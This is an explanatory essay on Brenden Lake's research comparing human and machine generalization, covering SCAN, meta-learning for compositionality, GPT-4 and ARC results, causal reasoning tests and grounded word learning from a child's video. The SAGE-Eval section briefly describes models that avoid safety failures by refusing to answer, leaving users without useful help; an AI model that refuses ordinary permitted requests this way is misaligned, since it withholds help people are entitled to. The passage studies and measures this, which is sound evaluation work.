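# Brenden Lake on the limits and prospects of large language models

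## Who Brenden Lake is and what he asks of language models

Brenden Lake is a cognitive scientist at Princeton University who compares how people and machines learn. Much of his recent work is relevant to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. An LLM is a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, change gradually during training. It learns by predicting the next word or part of a word in very large amounts of text, and its developers usually then train it further. Lake asks whether LLMs learn and generalize the way people do and, where they don't, what they lack.

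Lake trained in two long-competing approaches to modeling the mind. At Stanford his master's adviser was James McClelland, who helped revive neural networks as models of thought in the 1980s. At MIT, where he finished his doctorate in 2014, he worked under Joshua Tenenbaum, who models thinking with probabilities and structured, program-like representations. His curriculum vitae (Lake, 2025) then lists a fellowship and a faculty post at New York University, part-time research at Meta AI from 2018 to 2022, and, since 2025, an associate professorship in computer science and psychology at Princeton. When Princeton Computer Science announced the appointment, it quoted his view that people are "still smarter than machines in so many different ways".

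His lab also uses AI to study people. In August 2026 he gave a keynote at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference on how advances in AI can help with classic debates in cognitive science (CCN, *Keynote Lecture*).

In the abstract for an earlier Princeton University talk, *Towards more human-like learning in machines*, Lake described two gaps between people and machines, one in data and one in generalization. On the data gap, Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, estimate that the best language models train on trillions of words, while a child learns language from millions. The argument about the generalization gap is much older than LLMs.

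### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

A child who has just learned to "skip" can also skip twice, skip backwards or skip around a cone without being taught each one. This ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts is called systematic, or compositional, generalization. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability and are therefore not plausible models of the human mind.

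Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rests on a contrast with symbolic systems, which store symbols and apply rules to them much as a conventional computer program does. A rule for "twice" in such a system has an empty slot, and whatever fills the slot gets repeated. A system with that rule and the verb "jump" will necessarily understand "jump twice". Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that nothing in the design of a standard neural network guarantees this. The network learns statistical regularities from examples, and it may or may not end up treating "jump" as it treats "run". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of the mind should explain why people have this ability, and a network that happened to acquire it would leave that unexplained.

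Russin and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows how to tell from a speaker's behavior whether they have the rule for combining words. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to join them, while another has learned the hundred sentences as separate facts. The two behave identically on those sentences, but if both are taught a new name in a single sentence, only the first will understand that name with the other nine predicates. Lake's experiments on generalization follow much the same plan, introducing a new word by itself and then asking for combinations.

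Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, describe two main replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some critics answered that people are less systematic and rule-like than the argument assumes. Others granted that the simplest networks fall short but held that more sophisticated architectures can do better. The two replies are compatible, but assessing the first requires measuring how rule-like people are, while assessing the second requires building and testing better architectures. For a long time, both camps relied mainly on thought experiments about people.

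### What networks lacked in 2017

Lake came to this dispute through a broader one. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues asked what the neural networks of the day were missing. Their answer began with two things that infants already have. These are intuitive physics, such as the expectation that a solid object will not vanish or pass through another, and intuitive psychology, the expectation that people and animals have goals. They added three ingredients of fast learning: causal models of how things come about, compositionality (building new ideas out of old parts) and learning-to-learn (using earlier learning to speed up later learning).

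The list rested on a distinction between pattern recognition and model building. Pattern recognition finds features that predict the right label or the best move. In model building, a learner works out how a situation came about, and can then explain it, imagine how it could have been different or plan within it. Lake and colleagues considered model building the core of human thought and judged that most of the recent progress in neural networks had come in pattern recognition.

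Their most telling case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes. The Deep Q-Network, a well-known game-playing network from 2015, trained on about 924 hours of play, while the professional gamer it was compared with had about two. In a controlled test, the network still reached less than 10% of the human level. Improved versions later reached 96% of the gamer's score, but only after far more practice than a person needs. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after playing for at most 20 minutes. This was not a controlled experiment, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. People can also try a new goal immediately, such as losing as quickly as possible or touching every ice floe exactly once, whereas the network would need retraining.

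One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because the human player brings years of experience to the game and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch, so a machine that learns as they do must also bring prior knowledge to new tasks. They took no position on whether that knowledge is inborn or learned. An LLM does not start from scratch either, since it has been trained on a large part of what people have written before anyone gives it a new task. The 2017 criticism of blank-slate networks therefore does not apply to LLMs as it stands. Lake and colleagues had expected later networks to look very different, and they described their aim as building on the successes of neural networks.

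### The SCAN test

Of these ingredients, Lake tested compositionality most directly. He and the linguist Marco Baroni designed SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must turn into actions. The command "jump" means JUMP, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means a left turn and then a jump. Thirteen words and six actions yield 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), presented at a machine-learning conference in 2018, reports the results.

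Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and was then the standard design in machine translation. Today's LLMs use a later design, the transformer. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and the best accuracy depended heavily on the split.

| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
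| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The "jump" test made SCAN known. The network trained on "run", "run twice", "walk", "walk twice" and thousands of longer commands, along with many repetitions of "jump" on its own. It was then tested on "jump twice" and almost always got it wrong.

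The network did much better with "turn left" because the left-turn action occurs throughout the training data. "Walk left", for example, also starts with a left turn, so the training data included that action in longer sequences. JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal representations of the commands, using a similarity score on which 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", while "jump" scored 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned about them to "jump".

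Even when the network did well on the "turn left" test, its mistakes were odd. In one typical run it made only 45 errors, all on conjunctions in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake it is hard to imagine a person making.

Lake and Baroni themselves raised a fair objection to the "jump" test: a single bare command gives a network little evidence that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking. So they added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalize, but gradually and with more examples, whereas a learner who had grasped the rule would need none. A small translation experiment had a similar result. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am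 daxy" with its French translation, an English-to-French network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy", compared with all eight with the familiar word "tired".

Other researchers soon questioned how much of the failure came from the set-up. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) repeated the experiments with more careful tuning, including a rule for when to stop training, and found that well-tuned networks do generalize to some degree on SCAN, with simpler ones doing better. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) reported in *Rearranging the Familiar* that further tests strengthened the original conclusion. The 1.2% is best taken as the score of particular networks under particular training, not of neural networks in general. These networks were also small and learned from SCAN alone, and Lake and Baroni then only suspected that people would find the task easy. The result showed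 only that a network can score almost perfectly on new commands that resemble its training data and still fail to put a new verb into a familiar pattern.

### Meta-learning, in-context learning and grounding

Lake and Baroni suggested several remedies, including building more structure into the networks and learning-to-learn, which researchers now usually call meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning new ones. For example, in one problem "jump" might mean B, so the right answer to "jump twice" is B B. In the next problem "jump" means C, and the answer is C C. Because the meaning of "jump" changes, the network can only do well by using the definition it gets in each problem and applying "twice" to it.

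Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, tried this on SCAN by reshuffling which verb went with which action from one problem to the next. The resulting network passed several of the tests that earlier networks had failed. The idea later developed into meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which Lake and Baroni used in 2023 to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn.

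LLMs do something similar, though nobody planned it. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or definitions in the prompt, with no change to the network's weights. If a user types that "to dax" means to hop on one foot and asks what "dax twice" means, a model that answers "hop on one foot two times" has learned the word in context. Irie and Lake see a close relation between the two kinds of learning. Ordinary text often introduces a term and then uses it again in a new phrase, so a network predicts the next word better if it picks up the term quickly. On this account, training on text already contains some meta-learning, which would help to explain why LLMs do better than the networks of 2018. This does not establish how far their skill extends. In 2023, Lake and Baroni still called systematicity at least an open question for GPT-4.

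Understanding words also takes more than combining them correctly. Grounding is the connection of words to perception, action and the world rather than only to other words. A model trained on text alone can learn that "ball" tends to occur near "throw" and "round". *Professor Brenden Lake Zeroes In Where Machine and Human Intelligence Meet* (Spike, 2025) describes a different sort of network, which Lake's team trained on video from a camera on a young child's helmet. Given the word "ball", the network often picked out the picture of a ball. This is a simple case of grounding, which Lake has argued matters for what words mean.

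### Lake's position

Lake and Irie credit LLMs with real abilities, and trace some of the most impressive to training text that happens to reward those abilities and gives the models practice at them. Lake does not expect scale alone (more data, computing power and parameters) to make machines learn as people do. He thinks larger models and more varied training may help, but a network's skills tend to stay close to the kinds of problem it has practised, and LLMs still need vastly more text than a child hears. He wants to find out which incentives and kinds of experience would let a machine generalize like a person from roughly as much experience as a person gets.

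## Tests that compare language models with people

Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in their 2023 paper addressing Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They called these experiments preliminary and put them in a supplement. GPT-4 worked on the same kind of problem as a group of people, so its score can be compared with theirs.

### An invented language

The test uses a small invented language in which each phrase stands for a row of colors. The test-taker gets 14 example phrases with their answers and then has to work out ten new phrases. People answered with colored circles and GPT-4 with the names of colors. Lake and Baroni reassigned the words and colors at random between runs. In the version they print, the seven words work like this:

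| Word | What it does | An example from the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dax, fep, blicket, gazzer | Stand for yellow, red, pink and green | gazzer → GREEN |
| wif | Repeats the color before it three times | dax wif → YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
| zup | Puts the color before it on both sides of the color after it | fep zup dax → RED YELLOW RED |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | blicket kiki fep → RED PINK |

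Neither people nor GPT-4 saw the rules in the middle column. They had to infer them from the examples.

One of the new phrases is "fep kiki gazzer wif". "Gazzer wif" gives GREEN GREEN GREEN, and "kiki" puts those before the RED from "fep", so the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN RED. A test-taker might instead apply "kiki" first and repeat the result, which would give GREEN RED GREEN RED GREEN RED. An example in the prompt rules this out, because "blicket kiki fep wif" means RED RED RED PINK.

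The design follows the "jump" test in SCAN. "Gazzer" appears only by itself in the examples, but all ten new phrases contain it. Two of those phrases also require answers with six colors, while no example answer has more than four.

| Who took the test, and how | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| 25 people | 80.7% |
| GPT-4, all ten questions at once, examples and questions sorted from short to long | 58.0% |
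| GPT-4, one question at a time, examples sorted | 39.0% |
| GPT-4, best result with five extra practice problems | 33.0% |
| GPT-4, all ten questions at once, random order | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5, examples sorted | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, examples in random order | 17% |

People did well at this but made some systematic mistakes. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave every word exactly one color, as if the language had no words like "wif". With "kiki", they sometimes kept the colors in the order of the words, which for the phrase above would give RED GREEN GREEN GREEN. These mistakes lend some support to the old reply that people are less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Still, people got 72.5% right even when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

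GPT-4 scored 58%, far above guessing, so it had learned something about the rules. But the questions were sorted, which made the test easier by revealing roughly how long each answer should be. The drop to 14% in random order seems more informative to me than the 58%, because the rules don't depend on the order of the examples.

The ten runs in random order also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

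The comparison somewhat favoured people over GPT-4. People learned the language in four stages, starting with one arranging word at a time. They practised reproducing hidden answers, received corrections, and spent an average of 23 minutes on the experiment. Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people and excluded five who failed attention checks. They also dropped the 13% of the remaining data in which participants had not mastered the study examples within three attempts, so the 80.7% figure covers only attentive people who had already learned the examples.

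GPT-4 got a plain prompt and no corrections. Its replies were limited to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) for a single question, or 256 for all ten, which left little room to work through a phrase step by step. No one gave people the examples in random order, so there is no human figure to compare with the 14%.

The extra practice problems were a poor substitute for the human lessons, because each problem gave the words new meanings, while people practised the same language throughout. In one problem "gazzer" meant YELLOW and "fep" was an arranging word, but in the test "gazzer" meant GREEN and "fep" meant RED.

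The test is good evidence that GPT-4 did not apply the rules reliably, but weaker evidence of how far it was behind people. Lake and Baroni left GPT-4's systematicity an open question and wrote that better prompts or future models might do better. In Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*, Armando Solar-Lezama, an MIT computer scientist who had written a paper with Lake in 2020 but had no part in this one, called such tasks "really hard for systems like GPT-4 to do out of the box". The task is much easier with targeted training, which let Lake and Baroni's own small MLC networks average over 90%.

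Nobody seems to have published a rerun on a newer model. The full set of responses Lake and Baroni put online covers only people and versions of MLC. The 58% is therefore a result for GPT-4 in 2023, and quoting it as a limit on LLMs in general would be a mistake.

### Safety facts in new situations

The same ability matters outside invented languages. An LLM may answer correctly when asked whether whole cherry tomatoes are safe for a one-year-old, yet fail to warn a parent who only asks for lunch ideas. SAGE-Eval (2025), which Lake worked on with Y. H. Chen and Guy Davidson, tests whether LLMs apply safety facts in such situations.

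*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses SAGE-Eval and describes the test. SAGE-Eval covers 104 facts from health, safety and regulatory authorities. Its prompts touch on a fact only indirectly, so the model has to notice the hazard and bring it up unasked. An LLM judge marks each answer pass or fail, so the judge's mistakes can affect the score.

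The scoring rewards consistency. Each fact has several prompts, and a model's pass rate for a fact is the share of those prompts it passes. The "safety curve" S(τ) gives the fraction of facts with a pass rate of at least τ. If one model always gives the warning for half of the facts and never for the rest, and another gives it half of the time for every fact, both average 50%. But at τ = 1, where a fact counts only if the model gives the warning every time, the first model scores 50% and the second scores zero. An average would not show this difference, which is the one that matters for systematic generalization.

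A model could also play safe by refusing to answer, but then the parent still does not learn about the tomatoes. Safe-SAGE-Eval, a companion set of harmless prompts, helps identify models that have merely learned to refuse. This scoring compares answers with established facts, whereas the test with the invented language compares them with what people would say.

### Causal reasoning

Lake's 2017 list of what neural networks lacked included causal models. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues tested a simple kind of causal reasoning in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. They compared the models with 48 people from an experiment published in 2017.

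Every problem had two independent causes and one shared effect. In a sociology version, living in big cities and having little interest in religion both raise social mobility. The person or model learned the state of some of these variables and rated how likely another one was, from 0 to 100. The other versions came from economics and meteorology. The original experimenters picked all three fields because students would know little about them.

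These problems require "explaining away". If the grass is wet, it may have rained, or the sprinkler may have been on. Finding out that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, since the wet grass already has an explanation. A learner who only associates things that go together would wrongly rate rain as more likely.

As their norm, Dettki and colleagues used a causal Bayes net, a standard probabilistic model of causes and effects. It gives the chance of the effect as

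P(effect) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₀))

Each C is 1 if that cause is present and −1 if it is absent, w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the causes, and w₀ covers everything else. Suppose each cause is present half the time and all three weights are 1, which is close to the values that best fit people's answers. If the effect has occurred, the chance that one cause is present is 73% when the other is absent, but only 57% when the other is present.

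GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, treating one cause as evidence for the other. People made a related mistake when they knew nothing about the effect, taking one cause as a sign of the other although the two were independent. Claude made this mistake the least.

| | Correlation with the fitted norm | Average error, in points out of 100 |
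| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.893 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 12.0 |
| People | 0.783 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 19.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.674 | 23.4 |

Claude was closer to the norm than people were on both measures, and GPT-4o was closer only on the correlation. The norm is less strict than it sounds, because Dettki and colleagues fitted the weights to each person's or model's own answers. A good fit means the answers are consistent with some causal model, which may or may not be accurate.

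The LLMs also seem to have used outside knowledge about subjects such as economics and the weather, while people apparently treated the stories as abstract puzzles. The fitted strengths of the two causes differed by only 0.12 for the average person but by at least 0.45 for every LLM, and the LLMs' fitted strengths varied more from story to story. Using outside knowledge would often help in ordinary life, but it makes pure reasoning harder to test.

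Some of the gap may come from the procedure. People answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their ratings near the middle, and they could look at a diagram of the causes throughout. The experiment also covered only one arrangement of three variables. Still, it shows that an LLM from the 2024 generation could do better than people on at least one small test of an ability that Lake had listed as missing.

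### ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has its own rule, ARC became a well-known test of how machines handle unfamiliar problems.

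*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which Lake co-authored, measured how well ordinary people do on the puzzles. An earlier estimate of 83.8% came from only 40 of the easier puzzles. LeGris and colleagues recruited 1,729 people online and covered all 800 public puzzles, with roughly ten to twelve people on each. Participants had three attempts per puzzle and learned after each one only whether it was correct.

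On the 400 harder puzzles, known as the evaluation set, people averaged 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. On the 400 easier ones, they averaged 76.2% after three. About a quarter of the people given the harder puzzles did not finish, and depending on how they would have done, the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%. A third of the people solved every hard puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. Although a typical person fails many of the puzzles, 790 of the 800 were solved by at least one person.

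The LLMs of 2024 scored well below people. A system that had GPT-4o write about 8,000 candidate programs per puzzle scored 42.0% on the harder puzzles with two attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a simple prompt, scored about 21% on a subset of 150 puzzles. Of the 400 harder puzzles, people solved 225 that the GPT-4o system did not, and the system solved two that people did not.

This lead has since disappeared. There are now three versions of the test, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for two leading models of November 2026:

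| Version | Task | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | The original kind of grid puzzle | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A newer set of grid puzzles | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Interactive games with no stated rules or goal | 100% | 97.7% |

Only the ARC-AGI-1 scores are directly relevant to H-ARC, and even they come from different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues used public puzzles, while ARC Prize, the organization behind the competition, reports leading scores on puzzles it keeps private or shares only in part. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The newest models therefore score far above the average online participant and about the same as those two people. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, which shows that people can solve the puzzles but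 doesn't provide an average human score.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also needed the adapter. The adapter does not seem unfair, since people can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but a score obtained with it measures the model and its memory system together.

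GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The 2015 network, by contrast, learned Frostbite far more slowly than people. An LLM can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game very quickly, though it does so after a huge amount of earlier training. The result therefore shows how fast a trained model adapts, but it does not change Lake's point about total experience.

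### How far a score goes

Such results date quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. Some of that jump came from the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. But GPT-6 Astra still scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, about eight times the July figure. A 2023 result for GPT-4 is much older than any of these scores.

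A high score can mislead too. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticizes treating accuracy as a direct measure of ability. If the intended rule of a puzzle is to keep the tallest shape, and the tallest shape in every example also has the most squares, a solver who keeps the shape with the most squares will get the right answer without having found the rule. One remedy is to ask for the rule as well as the answer, and LeGris and colleagues collected written explanations from their participants.

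Even when a solver finds the correct rule, these tests don't show how it became able to do so. A person and an LLM may both solve a puzzle after three examples, but their earlier experience is very different, and none of the tests controls what a commercial model has already read or practised. To find out which kinds of training produce systematic generalization, researchers need networks whose entire training they can control.

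## Networks trained to learn more like people

For their 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni trained small networks from scratch only on language puzzles, so the researchers knew everything in the training data. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), gives a network a lot of practice at learning new words and combining them.

### How MLC works

Each practice problem, or episode, has its own invented language:

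1. A program draws a random grammar. Four words each stand for a color, and three others arrange the colors of the words next to them. If "tufa" is PURPLE and "dax" is RED, a rule for "lug" might turn "tufa lug dax" into RED PURPLE RED PURPLE PURPLE.
2. The program uses this grammar to write 14 example phrases with their answers, and ten new phrases.
3. The network receives the examples and a new phrase together, but never the grammar, and produces a row of colors.
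4. The training procedure compares that row with the target answer and adjusts the network's weights to make the target more likely.
5. The next episode brings a new grammar, so memorized meanings are no help.

Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 episodes, going through the set 50 times. They also had the network copy the answers to the example phrases, an easy exercise that turned out to be important for training.

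At test time the network's weights stay fixed. It gets examples from a language whose grammar Lake and Baroni kept out of training, so anything it learns about that language it learns in context, as an LLM does from a prompt. The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no built-in rules or symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to follow symbolic rules, so a network with those rules built in would not have answered their argument.

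### Results on the test given to people

Lake and Baroni gave MLC the same color-language test as people and GPT-4. The best of ten training runs got every phrase right, and a typical run averaged 92.9%, well above both people and GPT-4. The same transformer, trained only on the 14 examples without meta-learning, scored 0% in all ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni stopped its training at the most favorable moment. MLC's success therefore depended on the practice it got through meta-learning.

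They also wanted the network to make the mistakes people make. During training, 80% of the target answers followed the grammar, and the other 20% copied typical human errors, such as giving every word exactly one color or swapping the two sides of a rule. The table compares people with the best run when it samples its answers, so that it sometimes gives a less likely one.

| | People | MLC |
| --- | --- | --- |
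| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that give each word one color | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with the swapping word that keep the colors in word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks because MLC's training included wrong answers at about the human rate. Its mix of errors matches people's only roughly. A hand-written symbolic model with the same built-in biases predicted people's answers about as well as MLC did. MLC therefore shows that an ordinary transformer can reproduce human behavior on this task, but not that people work like the transformer.

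A second experiment showed a clearer difference between the two models. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven made-up phrases without seeing any examples. Most people gave each word one color, kept the colors in the order of the words, and gave different phrases different answers. MLC, trained on some participants' guesses, predicted the others' guesses much better than the symbolic model did, because it could also pick up patterns that nobody had written into it.

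### SCAN and COGS

MLC also did well on SCAN, the test in which networks had failed to combine "jump" with familiar words, and on a harder test called COGS. In COGS a network translates an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A balloon was drawn by Emma", the formula has to record that there is a balloon and that Emma drew it. COGS checks 21 kinds of generalization, of which 18 concern words in new roles, such as a noun that appears only once in training, and 3 concern new sentence structures.

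For these tests, Lake and Baroni reshuffled the meanings of words of the same type from episode to episode, as Lake had done in 2019, but kept the meanings of words like "twice" fixed. This practice is easier than the color languages because the network can store the meaning of "twice" in its weights. It also requires the researchers to decide which words are interchangeable.

| Test | Error with ordinary training | Error with MLC |
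| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, new combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Both columns show results for the same transformer design. But MLC's error rate was 100% when SCAN required longer action sequences than any in training, and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

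### Why MLC succeeds and fails

Lake and Baroni explain both results by what the network has practised. A problem is in-distribution if it resembles the problems in training, and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. "Jump twice" is out-of-distribution for a network that has only seen "jump" alone. MLC makes it in-distribution by giving the network thousands of episodes of practice at learning a verb from one example and then combining it with other words. MLC cannot do this for kinds of problem that never came up in practice, and the reshuffled SCAN episodes contained no practice at producing longer answers than those in the training data.

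Lake and Baroni found 26 rules that had no equivalent in any training episode, and their three best networks learned them from examples with over 99% accuracy. However, the same random process had generated the training rules, and the test applied each new rule only to pairs of single color words. The test therefore shows that the networks could learn a new rule, but not that they could combine it with others.

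Human habits carried over less well. If "dax" means red, people tend to assume that an unknown word means something else, but they relax this assumption when the examples contradict it. In a further experiment, 68.2% of people's answers followed the assumption, compared with 98.0% for a network that had not been trained on such cases. The network was at a disadvantage because it had no information about how many colors were available, which influenced people's answers. MLC reached 68.6% after training on people's answers in this experiment, so the close match is a good fit to known answers rather than a prediction.

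### The objection from *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) argues that MLC does not meet the 1988 challenge. It first examines how new the test languages were. If one ignores which word has which color or rule, 179 of the 200 languages in Lake and Baroni's validation set use a combination of rules that had already appeared in training. A network could therefore do well by recognizing a stored combination and working out which word has which color or rule.

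Woydt and colleagues then reran one of the trained networks and looked for odd mistakes. In the worst of the 200 episodes, it got only 41% of the answers right. One word in that episode's language doubled a color and another tripled it, but the network kept treating the doubling word as if it tripled. The only example of the doubling word also contained the tripling word, so a solver had to separate their effects. The researchers expect a systematic reasoner to manage this, or at least to suspect that two different words have different meanings.

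In another episode, Woydt and colleagues added their own phrases containing a word they call "around". The network usually grouped "around" with the next two words instead of just the next one. For one phrase, its answers also varied between tries, and six out of ten were correct. The researchers consider this kind of inconsistency worse than a wrong assumption applied consistently, because nothing about the rules explains it. MLC answers in one pass, and they want networks that first check a guessed rule against the examples and correct it.

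The 41% comes from the worst of 200 episodes, and a typical MLC run averaged 95.3% on the validation set. People also got about a fifth of the phrases wrong in their own test. I think Lake and Baroni's claim that a network can be about as systematic as people on this sort of task still holds. But a high score doesn't provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

The network's limit to familiar kinds of problem may be less of a weakness because, as Russin and colleagues point out, human compositionality could have the same limit. Evolution or earlier experience may have prepared people to combine ideas freely in certain areas but not in a completely new one. Lake and Baroni add suggestive evidence from development. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics or logic. But Lake and Baroni also concede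 that no child practises on thousands of random grammars. And the comparison with people doesn't apply to the network's confusion of doubling with tripling, which happened on the kind of problem it had practised.

### From words to visual puzzles

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a group in Munich, tested whether the method works outside language. For *Compositional-ARC*, they built grid puzzles in the style of ARC. In one puzzle, objects of a certain shape rotate, objects of a certain color move one cell to the right, and objects with a certain neighbor grow to the left. The examples show each change alone and each pair of changes together. The solver then has to apply all three to an object that meets all three conditions.

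They trained a transformer with 5.7 million parameters on about 83,000 such episodes, each with different rules. They then tested it on combinations of three changes that had not occurred together in training.

| Model | Correct grids |
| --- | --- |
| MLC network, 5.7 million parameters | 78.26% |
| 8-billion-parameter model built for ARC, after extra training on the test puzzles' examples | 78.20% |
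| The same model without the extra training | 0.70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99% |
| o3-mini, on its low setting | 0.53% |

Across four ways of dividing the puzzles into training and test sets, the small network averaged 86.73%. Without the examples with pairs of changes, its average fell to 21.01%, so it was much better at adding a third change to a known pair than at building the whole combination from single changes.

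The LLMs nearly always got the colors right but usually got the shapes wrong. In over 30% of its errors, o3-mini applied only one of the three changes. When Mondorf and colleagues instead showed the models three examples of the full combination, o3-mini reached 64.04% and GPT-4o 22.28%, so combining the changes was much of the difficulty.

The comparison favours the small network, which had practised this exact type of puzzle tens of thousands of times, while the general-purpose LLMs got no special training for it. Such training made a large difference for the model built for ARC, which went from under 1% to the same score as MLC after extra training on the examples. These results are stronger evidence for the value of targeted practice than for a lasting weakness in LLMs. The LLMs are also from 2024 and early 2025, well before the models that now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1.

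### Learning words from one child's video

MLC involves no grounding, because its words refer only to colored symbols. To study grounding, Lake's team used head-camera video that one child recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking hours over the period. The training data contained 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

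The network has two parts. One turns a video frame into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the vectors of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two occurred together, and less similar if they didn't. The training data doesn't label which word in "you want to pour that in the bucket?" goes with which object. But if buckets are in view more often when someone says "bucket" than at other times, the vectors for the word and the sight of a bucket gradually become more similar.

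Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, give the formula for this type of training. For frame i in a batch, the penalty is

−log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ) ]

Here vᵢ is the vector of the frame, uᵢ is the vector of its utterance, and the sum runs over all utterances in the batch. The dot product measures similarity, and τ, set to 0.07, controls how much small differences count. Suppose a batch has four utterances, and the frame's similarity is 0.5 with the right one and 0.3 with each of the others. The fraction is then about 0.85, which can be read as an 85% probability for the right match, and training pushes it closer to 1. A second penalty does the same in the other direction, matching the utterance to its frame.

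Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures, much as researchers test infants. They first used frames from the child's own videos for 22 common words, then photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background.

| | Child's own videos | New photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same training, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
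| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

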